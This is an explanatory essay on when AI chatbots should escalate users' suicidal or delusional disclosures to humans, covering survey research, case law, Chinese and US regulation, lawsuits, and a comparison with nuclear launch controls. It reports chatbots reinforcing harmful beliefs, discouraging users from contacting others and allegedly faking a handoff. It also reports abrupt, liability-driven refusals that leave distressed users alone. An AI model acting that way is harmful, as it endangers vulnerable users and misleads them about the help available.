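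In *"It Is Never Okay to Talk about Suicide"* (2020), the same researchers asked 66 clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts why they had hidden them. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even for mild thoughts. Pilots who hide symptoms to keep their licence have a similar motive. Shame was a less common reason. About half of the clients said they would be more honest if the threat of hospital were smaller or more under their control. Nev Jones and colleagues interviewed 40 young people who had been involuntarily hospitalised, and many said the experience had made them less willing to disclose suicidal feelings.

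This fear currently leads some people to use chatbots, but they would lose that reason if chatbots were known for reporting users. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 21.3% of participants said they had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and nobody to look after him if she went into hospital.

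A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let d be the share of people at risk who would stop confiding, b the average benefit of escalation to each person who still confides, and l the average loss to each person who stops. Escalation does more good than harm overall when:

(1 − d) × b > d × l

If escalation led a third of people at risk to stop confiding, it would do more good than harm overall only if it helped each of the others more than half as much as silence hurt each person who stopped. Nobody has measured how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot, how much their silence would hurt them, or how much escalation would help the others.

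The loss, l, is especially uncertain because confiding in a chatbot is not always good for people. In the same survey, 54% of participants, and 66.7% of those with active suicidal thoughts, said that AI had at least once normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Yet participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the rest. People who stop confiding in one chatbot may move to a less careful one or tell nobody.

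How many people withhold information probably depends on the kind of escalation. Users have little reason to hide anything if they can refuse the help offered. Police visits give them a strong reason, even if the visits are rare, because users don't know what would trigger one and may expect it whenever they mention suicide. Blanchard and Farber's results suggest that a service should explain in advance exactly what would lead it to involve someone else.

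### What users say they want

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* found reluctance towards resources and handoff among people with more markers of risk. This has two plausible explanations. People in acute danger may reject help because the crisis has narrowed their thinking, as Whiteside describes, which would be a reason to press them. Or they may know from experience what intervention is like, in which case their reluctance is evidence about the help itself. The survey cannot separate the two. Participants ranked replies to an imagined disclosure, and their preferences do not show which reply would keep a person safe.

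Two other findings are more useful for design. Almost nine in ten participants had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support, but those who received it more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. In contrast, the odds that a participant had contacted a trusted person roughly doubled with each step up in how often the chatbot suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer. This does not prove that the suggestion works, because people who already had someone to contact may have been more likely to get it, but it would be easy to test in a trial.

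Second, participants rated honesty about the chatbot's limits as the most important of seven qualities, followed by openness about the limits of privacy. Emotional warmth came last. Reading users' conversations without telling them is hard to reconcile with these priorities.

Ajmani and colleagues' respondents were even less keen on helplines. More than half had never tried one in any crisis, and none reported contacting one after the conversation they described, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. One said the repetition was frustrating and went to sleep. A third had chosen AI because they feared human judgement, and a quarter because they did not want to be a burden. The study recruited its 53 respondents through a mental health charity, and most were satisfied with the chatbot. Like every survey of this kind, it excludes anyone who died or became too ill to answer.

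The people in Whiteside's focus groups had already joined a support group, which may explain why they welcomed a contact arranged in advance. Whiteside told NPR that the feature might particularly suit people who know how much human connection can help in a crisis. Jennifer Lockman said that suicidal people often think they are a burden, which fits the most common reason in the larger survey. She added that a chatbot cannot help a patient decide whom to choose the way a trained clinician can. Someone who believes that others would be better off without them may need that help before they can name anyone.

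### Escalate early, or stay and lead the person to help

Whiteside argues for escalating early. In the interview with Frances, she said a chatbot should first establish whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go. In an acute crisis, it should offer to connect the person to 988 and suggest ways to lower their distress while they are on the line. The greater the distress, the more firmly it should direct them towards other people. She wants chatbot companies to help fund crisis services so that someone is available when a chatbot refers a person. But she and other suicide prevention specialists urged the companies to avoid "carceral responses", which rely on police or confinement, so the early escalation she proposes is largely voluntary.

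Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that some chatbots refuse to engage beyond a standard helpline message mainly to protect their developers from liability. A teenager who mentions distress for the first time and gets only a standard message in reply may not bring it up again. As an alternative, they propose the community helper, who is a teacher, religious leader or peer with some training in how to recognise a crisis and guide a person to care.

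A chatbot in this role would ask directly about risk and keep talking with the user before and during a referral. It would help the user find a realistic next step, such as a local peer group or telephone counselling, and might help them write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would also tell them that trained humans are more reliable than it is. If the user needed emergency care, the chatbot would recommend it even if they objected.

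Both sides want the chatbot to lead people towards human help. They differ mainly over what to do when a person hesitates. Whiteside would press harder as distress rises, while Kaveladze and colleagues would keep the conversation going as long as the user sees it as the best help available. The right choice may depend on how much time there is. Someone who intends to act tonight cannot wait for a gradual approach, but someone with recurring thoughts may accept help next week that they would refuse today.

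No trial has compared the two approaches. The community helper model assumes that a chatbot can reliably ask about risk, but this was what chatbots did worst in the VERA-MH test. Kaveladze and colleagues acknowledge that longer conversations carry a risk of dependence. Several of them worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for a company that sells suicide prevention training, so they have some interest in the outcome. Their proposal also fits suicidal distress much better than psychosis. Marek does not think he needs help, and a chatbot that stays warmly engaged with his account of the radio could strengthen his belief.

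### Harm from abrupt refusal

Both sides agree that a chatbot should not simply withdraw. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested for a subtle form of withdrawal. Forty-three clinicians and trainees played invented clients in sessions with OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model, and disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. They then marked what each of the 829 replies contained.

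The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it invited them to say more in only 14% of replies. Such invitations became rarer as the conversation went on, so a person who kept revealing more would have been invited to continue less often. For a disclosure of past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first message to 0.8% at the seventh. The study tested one model from 2025 and did not measure how real users felt.

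*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) calls the distress that a sudden cut-off can cause "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It suggests that the cut-off may feel like rejection and discourage people from seeking help again. Its main example is one anonymous post by a user who had felt deeply understood until a safety warning ended the exchange. The post shows that the harm is possible, but not how common or serious it is.

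The proposed alternative is a gradual transition, in which the chatbot explains its limits before any crisis arises. If a safety rule later applies, the chatbot acknowledges the person's distress, explains the rule in plain words and says that the limit comes from its design, not from anything they did. It then offers a choice, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call, and checks that the plan suits them.

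This affects how a service should escalate as well as how it should refuse. If the chatbot stops replying while a reviewer reads the conversation, it may leave the user alone for an hour at the worst moment. Laura Reiley's proposal to withhold further advice until the user completes a safety plan carries some of the same risk, depending on what the chatbot says in the meantime. The chatbot could refuse any dangerous request and still help the user write the plan.

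### An adult who agreed in advance

Prior agreement, as in Trusted Contact, is the best answer to the problem of consent. The person decides while well who should be told if they become ill, much as some psychiatric patients write advance statements about their treatment. Holly Wilcox told NPR that the feature should ideally be offered to all users before any emergency.

Agreement can go out of date, however. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had no support except her boyfriend, and turned to AI because he was the problem. If she had named him as her contact a year earlier, an alert would have gone to him. A service could reduce this risk by asking users every few months whether they still want the same contact, and letting them name a second person.

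A chatbot provider that lets users agree in advance to have a contact alerted must also decide what happens when a user withdraws consent during a crisis. Letting the withdrawal take effect immediately respects the user's present wishes, but it defeats the purpose for anyone who signed up because they expected to refuse help later. One compromise is to let users choose, when they sign up, a waiting period before any withdrawal takes effect. This would bind only those who wanted it, but a day's delay could be dangerous for someone whose contact had become abusive.

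### An adult who did not agree

Marek has named nobody. At most he accepted terms of service, which is weak evidence that he expected a stranger to read his messages. Saltz and Leibowicz note that clinicians have a duty to break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and ask whether AI services should do the same.

The usual ethical ground for overriding an adult's refusal is that illness has impaired their ability to decide. Marek's belief about the radio raises that possibility, but a person can be deluded about one subject and still make sound decisions about another. A reviewer cannot settle the question by reading alone. Someone would have to talk to him, but a man who thinks a colleague is sending him secret messages may take a stranger's arrival in his private conversation as proof. An approach from his sister might frighten him less, unless she has become part of the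 delusion.

Escalation can reduce a person's privacy even if nobody contacts him. A flag and a reviewer's note amount to a mental health record, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots lack protections equivalent to American health privacy law. Users often cannot tell how long a company keeps what they wrote or what it does with it. In August 2025, OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. That reason is strong when the danger is uncertain or distant, but much weaker when an adult has said that they are about to act and will not speak to anyone, because the loss of privacy is then small compared with the loss of life.

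### A child whose parents may be part of the danger

Companies usually treat parents as the natural people to alert about a child. The proposal by Kaveladze and colleagues covers adults and older adolescents, but they accept that younger children need stricter safeguards and should have less control over what happens. For most children, a parent is probably the right person to tell.

But suppose that Lena, a 15-year-old, writes that she has thought about killing herself, and that her father will throw her out if he learns that she has a girlfriend. An alert that mentions only a concern about self-harm would not reveal that she has a girlfriend, but it would give her father a reason to question her and search her phone. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, an adult, had turned to AI because they had not come out to family or friends and lived among people they expected to judge them.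 A child in that position would also depend on their family for a home.

Alerting no one would be dangerous too. Before alerting a parent, a trained reviewer could check whether the conversation describes violence, abuse or rejection at home, a check that a fully automatic system cannot do reliably. If it does, the reviewer needs someone else to contact, such as a relative the child has named, a school counsellor or a child protection service. The chatbot service could ask young users to name such a person when they open an account, without showing the name to their parents.

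Specialised helplines are another option, but they depend on funding and political support. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 988 ran a dedicated service for LGBTQ young people from March 2023. The Trump administration ended it in July 2025, while its use was still growing, and in October 2026 the health department was restoring it. In the months between, a chatbot could have referred Lena to a service that no longer existed.

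## Who has a duty to act: clinicians, companies and the law

A psychiatrist treating Marek, a teacher Lena confides in, and a passenger who overhears Marek or Lena on a train might all feel they ought to act. Their legal positions are very different, and arguments about chatbots often apply one person's duty to a company whose position may be more like another's.

### Warning, protecting and rescuing

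The duty to warn a threatened third party comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. Prosenjit Poddar had told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police.

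In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court held that *Tarasoff* does not require therapists to disclose a danger that threatens only the patient, although people sometimes cite it as proof that therapists must report suicidal patients. A psychiatrist had concluded that his patient, Tammy Bellah, was suicidal, and after her death her parents sued him for not telling them. The court did recognise a duty to protect patients from self-harm. A psychiatrist who knows of the risk must take the preventive steps that good practice requires, which might be more frequent appointments or a stay in hospital. The parents still lost, because they had sued too late.

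English and American law mostly impose no duty to rescue a stranger, even when a phone call would be enough. France and Germany punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could do so safely, and Vermont has a milder law with a small fine. Legislators wrote these laws for bystanders, so it is unclear how they would apply to a company whose software flags a message from another country.

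Each duty would require something different of a chatbot company. A duty to warn could have covered the Tumbler Ridge account if the messages pointed to identifiable victims, but it would not cover Sophie Rottenberg. A duty to protect a patient would cover her if OpenAI owed her the same care as a clinician would, and a warm handoff might satisfy that duty. Only a general duty to rescue would cover every user the company noticed was in danger.

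### Why the duty depends on a relationship

American courts usually require a "special relationship" before they hold someone liable for failing to prevent harm. In a 2018 case about a student attacked by another student in a university laboratory, the California Supreme Court described the common features of such relationships. One side depends on the other for protection, and the other has more control over the means of providing it. The relationship also has boundaries, so the protecting side owes a duty to a limited group rather than to the public at large.

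Talking to someone about their despair does not by itself create this relationship. Kenneth Nally, aged 24, had received counselling from pastors at his church, who knew that he had already attempted suicide. After his death, his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to make such a referral, even when they know of the danger. The court worried that liability could deter people from seeking help, for fear that a disclosure would lead to involuntary commitment. Blanchard and Farber's survey of therapy clients later gave that worry some support.

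Schools and universities have stronger duties in some places. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors must use reasonable means to prevent a suicide when they have notice of a pupil's intent. Two counsellors had heard that a 13-year-old girl was talking about killing herself. She denied it when they questioned her, and they did not tell her father. In *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018), the highest court in Massachusetts recognised a more limited duty towards adult students. It applies when a university knows that a student has stated a plan or intention to die by suicide, or has attempted it while enrolled or shortly before enrolling. The university must then start its suicide prevention protocol. If it has none, it should arrange clinical care or, if the student refuses, alert the student's emergency contact. The court did not expect staff without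 clinical training to infer a risk that the student had not stated, and it found that MIT had not owed this duty to the student in the case.

Even therapists' duties differ from place to place. A California statute now limits liability under *Tarasoff* to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In 1999 the Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt a duty to warn, although Texas law allows therapists to alert the police or medical staff. In England, professional guidance permits doctors to break confidence to prevent serious harm, but the courts have not adopted the general rule in *Tarasoff*. Teachers throughout the United States must report suspected child abuse, but that duty does not settle what they must do when a pupil has suicidal thoughts and nobody suspects abuse.

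The law may also permit a disclosure without requiring it. For example, the US Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers give the contents of messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life. This exception does not cover disclosure to relatives. European data protection law allows companies to use personal data to protect someone's life, but for health data this applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it might not cover a competent adult who refuses.

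### Whether a chatbot company has such a relationship

One argument that companies have a duty to act is based on what they know. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI had months of his messages, far more than a passenger who overhears one remark on a train. By the reasoning in the MIT case, a stated intention to die should be enough to require some action.

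However, *Nally* shows that a court may find no duty even when people personally know of the danger. A flag is also less than personal knowledge if no employee has read the message, and most flags could be false. Basing the duty on knowledge alone would also give companies an incentive to turn off the detector to reduce their liability. Legislators can avoid this by requiring detection, as several American states have done.

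Another argument depends on reliance. In many places, someone who starts to help must do so with reasonable care, especially if the other person relies on that help and stops looking elsewhere. The alleged false handoff in the Shamblin case would be a clear example if the family proves it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges more broadly that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as trustworthy, assured parents that it was safe for teenagers and promoted it for managing users' health care. Features such as Trusted Contact and parental alerts may also invite reliance, because a parent who has switched on alerts may watch a child less closely.

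Companies can reply that they tell users the chatbot is not a professional, and that a promise to help obliges them to do only what they promised. ChatGPT's offer to alert a named contact about suicide risk does not commit OpenAI to finding a relative for Marek, who named nobody. Again, companies have a reason not to offer alerts, because a company that offers them takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't. A minimum legal duty for every company would reduce that difference.

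The argument from control is that the company designs the chatbot's replies, can interrupt a conversation at any moment and could build a connection to a counsellor, while a user can do none of this. The 2018 California ruling gives weight to this kind of imbalance. But the company has little control over the user. A hospital can keep a patient on a ward and check on him, while a chatbot company may not know which town a user is in. A duty can exist without custody, since Poddar was an outpatient, but his psychologist had at least examined him.

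A company's control over its chatbot strongly supports a narrower duty to take care that the chatbot does not endanger people. If the chatbot reinforced a user's dangerous plan or told him not to talk to his family, the company, unlike a stranger, would have added to the danger through its own product. The law has long required people to take care not to create such risks, whether or not they have a special relationship with the victim.

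The arguments support a more limited duty for OpenAI towards its 1.2 billion users than a therapist has towards a patient. The company should keep its product from making a crisis worse, be truthful about who is listening, and offer a real route to help when someone states an intention to die. The case for a broader duty is stronger when a company sells its chatbot as mental health support or as a companion, because it has then invited the dependence that courts look for. The MIT ruling may be a better model than *Tarasoff* for a chatbot company's duty, since it starts from what the person said and allows the institution to respond in stages.

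### How China required a human takeover and then dropped it

China came close to making human takeover compulsory. On 27 December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a person and interact emotionally with users. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Article 11 set out a graduated response:

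1. If a user showed extreme emotions or addiction, the provider had to take necessary measures to intervene.
2. If it identified a high-risk tendency that threatened the user's life, health or property, it had to send prepared messages that soothed the user and encouraged them to seek help, and offer ways to get professional assistance.
3. If the user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, "human operators shall take over the conversation". The provider also had to act promptly to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

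Providers had to collect those contacts when children and elderly people registered. The article set no time limit for the takeover and did not require the operator to have clinical training.

Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, called the takeover "striking and logistically complicated". They also cited Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, who argued that suddenly bringing another person into a sensitive conversation the user thought was private could make the problem worse.

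His objection is a good one, particularly for someone with a delusion like Marek's. It applies most strongly when someone the user has no reason to trust takes over unannounced. Much of it would no longer apply if the service had explained the possibility in advance and a trained worker asked permission before joining. But the user could then refuse, so the intervention would no longer be compulsory and would be closer to a warm handoff.

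The final measures came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) gives a full translation. Under Article 13, a provider that finds a user in a state of extreme emotion must still generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. The provider must take "necessary intervention measures such as providing corresponding assistance" and "promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact" when a user "clearly expresses an intention to commit self-harm or suicide", is in other extreme circumstances that threaten life or health, or faces a major loss of property.

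The regulators dropped the takeover requirement. Geopolitechs lists it among several rigid requirements that they relaxed, and attributes the changes to a more pragmatic approach. Daum's concern may have contributed, and so may the cost of keeping enough operators on duty, but nothing shows which mattered more.

The new wording still involves a human, but that human can be a relative with no training. Notification may reach more people than before because, under Article 12, providers must require users in general to supply necessary information such as a guardian or emergency contact, whereas Trusted Contact is optional. Article 13 makes no explicit exception for a guardian who is part of the danger, as Lena's father might be, though it allows the provider to contact someone else if the user has listed one. It also does not specify what the provider should tell the contact. Article 16 bars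 providers from giving users' conversations to third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise, which suggests that the provider should send a short warning without a transcript.

The duty also covers fewer services than it did in the draft. The measures apply only to "continuous emotional interaction services" and exclude question-answering tools and work assistants. Someone who confides in a general assistant may fall outside the rule, although even a writing assistant can become a confidant without being designed as one. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, with about 166 million, shut down their customised characters around the deadline and left their general assistants running. Some users had ten days' notice that they would lose characters they had talked to for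 years, which is a kind of abrupt refusal.

The fines are small. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider whose violation harms someone's life or health can be fined up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). An order to suspend the service would be a much greater threat to a large company.

### What the American rules require

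American states have mostly required companies to refer at-risk users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to crisis services (California Legislature, *CA SB243*). New York's law, which took effect two months earlier, requires companies to identify users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and refer them to a crisis service provider (Pluribus News, *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*).

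Many states followed in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve with such laws by mid-year, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* counts nearly a dozen. According to MultiState, all of them require a protocol and reasonable efforts to refer users to crisis resources such as 988. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, the subject of *Tarasoff*, but they still require a referral for the user, not a warning to the potential victim.

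*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares California's law with those of Oregon and Washington, which take effect in January 2027. Washington expressly allows "automated or human-mediated responses", so a company can comply without employing anyone to read or reply. Oregon goes a little further. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving the 988 details, the company must follow clinical best practice in providing "additional intervention". The law does not define this phrase, which might mean a warm handoff or just a more carefully written message from the chatbot.

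The table compares the main rules and two bills by the response they demand when someone expresses suicidal thoughts or intent.

| Rule | Status | Minimum response | Must a trained or company human act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Protocol and referral to crisis services | No |
| New York companion law | In force | Detection and referral to crisis services | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | From January 2027 | Detection and referral, automated or through a person | No |
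| Oregon SB 1546 | From January 2027 | Referral to 988, then "additional intervention" if the user continues | Unclear |
| California AB 1988 | Bill; reached the Senate in May 2026 | Warning, then a pause until a human reviews the case | Yes |
| US CHAT Act | Bill | Crisis resources, and an alert to the parent if the user is a child | No |
| China, draft | Replaced | Human takeover, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Yes |
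| China, final | In force | Intervention, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Not expressly |

None of the enacted American laws in the table clearly requires a human to be brought in, though their supporters sometimes describe them as if they did. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026), a press release from an Oregon crisis organisation, describes that state's law as connecting teenagers in crisis "to human care". The law's text requires a referral, contact details and a link, and a teenager reaches a human only by using them.

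The triggers are also narrow. They cover suicide and self-harm, and in some states eating disorders or threats to others, but not psychosis or mania as such. Like Trusted Contact, they would miss most of Marek's signs.

California's AB 1988 would go much further. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommends supporting the bill and names its sponsor as Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, which runs crisis lines. The first time a companion chatbot detected a "credible crisis expression", it would have to acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek human support and warn them what would happen next. The bill would also put a human in the loop in the strict sense, because a second such expression within 72 hours would suspend the chatbot's replies "until a human has reviewed the credible crisis expressions", according to an analysis by the California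 Legislature.

If the review were slow, however, the pause would amount to an abrupt refusal with a referral to 988. Users would also learn from the warning that another honest statement might end the conversation, which would give them a reason to stop being honest. The bill reached the state Senate on 21 May 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1988*, 2026).

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed more child-safety laws. They include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A session limit can end a child's conversation with a chatbot, but it doesn't put the child in touch with anyone.

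The CHAT Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require companies to alert a parent immediately when a child's conversation with a companion chatbot involves suicidal ideation. Software could send the alert without anyone checking whether it was safe to tell the parent. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would instead ban AI companions for children. Neither bill would give a suicidal adult access to a trained human.

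The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

From July 2027, California chatbot operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Oregon and Washington also require operators to publish counts. Gluck notes that the California and Oregon reports must leave out personal information. The counts will show how often the software displayed a referral, but not how many people called or whether anyone answered.

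### Chatbots as medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, so it could demand more of a chatbot sold as treatment. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had authorised. The panel considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would provide therapy to adults with depression, then variations such as sale without a prescription and use by children. It also discussed how such a device would recognise suicidal thoughts and when a clinician should become involved.

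The committee can only advise, so the meeting created no duty for any company. In January 2026 the FDA revised its general wellness guidance, which explains when the agency does not intend to regulate low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. That guidance doesn't require escalation either.

Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is likely to be regulated, while a general assistant mostly avoids regulation, even if far more depressed people use it. The FDA could require companies to make a clinician available to users as a condition of approving a therapy chatbot. That would not help Marek, who was using a product that wasn't sold as therapy.

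### The lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers and that the company was negligent. They also want the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT end conversations about methods of self-harm and notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that number is right, it could help OpenAI show that ChatGPT pointed Adam to help, but it could also help the family argue that ChatGPT had detected the danger and that pointing him to help was plainly not working.

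Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, including the Shamblin case. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three come from people who say that ChatGPT caused or worsened delusions or other psychological harm. The court has coordinated such cases, so one judge can deal with the questions they share. A ruling on whether OpenAI owed these users a duty of care could therefore affect several families at once.

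Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and for public nuisance. The state wants the court to stop the conduct described in the complaint. A deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's public statements were true, so the state could win without showing that OpenAI had to send anyone to help a user. The company might be able to comply with part of an order by changing its advertising.

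No court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot company must bring a human into a suicidal user's case. In the closest earlier case, a mother sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her teenage son in Florida. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including claims about the app's design, but Singer and Sheehan report that the parties later settled. The California cases could also end without an answer. A jury might award damages because ChatGPT's replies made a crisis worse, without having to decide whether someone at OpenAI should have intervened.

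## Human control in nuclear command

The law on chatbots is still unsettled, but nuclear forces have had detailed rules since the Cold War on where a person must act. They also have a procedure for removing staff from duty if they show psychiatric signs. The American rules are the best documented.

### From a missile warning to a launch order

If sensors picked up what looked like a missile attack on the United States, the response would run roughly as follows:

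1. Satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Operators check whether the equipment is working and whether the different sensors agree, then report how confident they are that an attack is under way. They have only a few minutes.
2. Senior officers hold a conference call to assess the warning. If they take it seriously, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and military advisers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) describes.
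3. The president decides whether to launch, and at what.
4. If the president orders a launch, he proves his identity with a code that he keeps with him, and the military sends a short coded order to the crews.
5. The crews check the order against codes in a locked safe. In a control centre for land-based missiles, two officers must then turn their keys together, and a second centre normally has to do the same.

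A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive. After subtracting the time needed for detection and launch, analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

The two keys are one application of the two-person rule, which covers all handling of nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical parts, and each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

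The rule does not apply to the president, who has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. His advisers must pass on and carry out the order. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command.

| Who | What they can stop | What they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor operators | A false alarm, by reporting that the signal is faulty | A launch that the president orders anyway |
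| Officers in the warning conference | An alert that other sensors do not support | A launch that the president orders anyway |
| The president | Any authorised launch, by not ordering it | A missile already in flight |
| Senior commanders | An illegal order, by refusing it | A lawful order that they think unwise |
| One member of a launch crew | A launch from their own post | Launches from other posts |

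Operators judge whether the warning data are sound, and launch crews judge whether the order is authentic. An underground crew sees a coded message but cannot tell whether the warning behind it was real. Only the president decides whether to launch, and nobody else has to agree.

CFR's *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports that some experts think the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from combining a single decision-maker with the option to launch before enemy missiles land. Defenders of this arrangement reply that enough American weapons would survive an attack to retaliate later, and that the president does not have to launch on a warning. Both sides can be right, because a president may feel compelled to launch even when waiting is an option.

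### The always/never problem

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, or they will not deter an enemy, but they must never work otherwise, whether by accident, theft or a crew acting on its own. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other.

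The two-person rule is a simple example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officers act independently, and that each has a 2% chance of being unable or unwilling to carry out a valid order and a 0.1% chance of trying to launch without one.

| Arrangement | A valid order fails | An unauthorised launch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either officer can launch alone | 1 in 2,500 | About 1 in 500 |
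| Both officers must act | About 1 in 25 | 1 in 1 million |

Requiring both officers makes an unauthorised launch about 2,000 times less likely, but it makes a valid order about 100 times more likely to fail. The military can offset some of that added risk of failure by giving several crews the means to launch the same missiles. The gain in safety also depends on the officers' independence, because two officers who believe the same forged message provide little more protection than one.

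Measures that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons can also make retaliation less certain. From the 1960s the United States fitted many weapons with coded locks, so that a stolen weapon would be useless, but a crew that never receives the code cannot use the weapon either. In the 1950s President Eisenhower had authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington, which made retaliation more certain but put the decision in more hands. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead. By most accounts it relied on sensors to detect a nuclear attack but left the final step to officers in a bunker.

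Submarines that an enemy cannot find ease the tradeoff between preventing a mistaken launch and preserving the ability to retaliate, because they let a president wait for better information without losing that ability. But when a decision must come within minutes, each extra check uses some of that time.

### Three false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber force showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers contacted the sites that ran the satellites and radars, and none had detected a missile. The alert lasted about six minutes. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computer, and the usual explanation is that someone loaded a training tape by mistake.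 NORAD afterwards built a separate site for testing.

A faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some zeros with twos, so displays at the Pentagon and the bomber headquarters showed 2 missiles, then 200, then other numbers. Bomber crews started their engines. But the totals changed erratically, unlike those in a real attack, different command posts saw different numbers, and the sensors had detected no missiles. The fault recurred three days later while engineers were looking for it. NORAD then added checks to catch corrupted messages.

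One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. In his memoirs Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that a military aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report an attack, and soon afterwards said it involved 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when the aide called again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The hour fits the 1980 alarm better than the 1979 one.

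Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had less information. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were already tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

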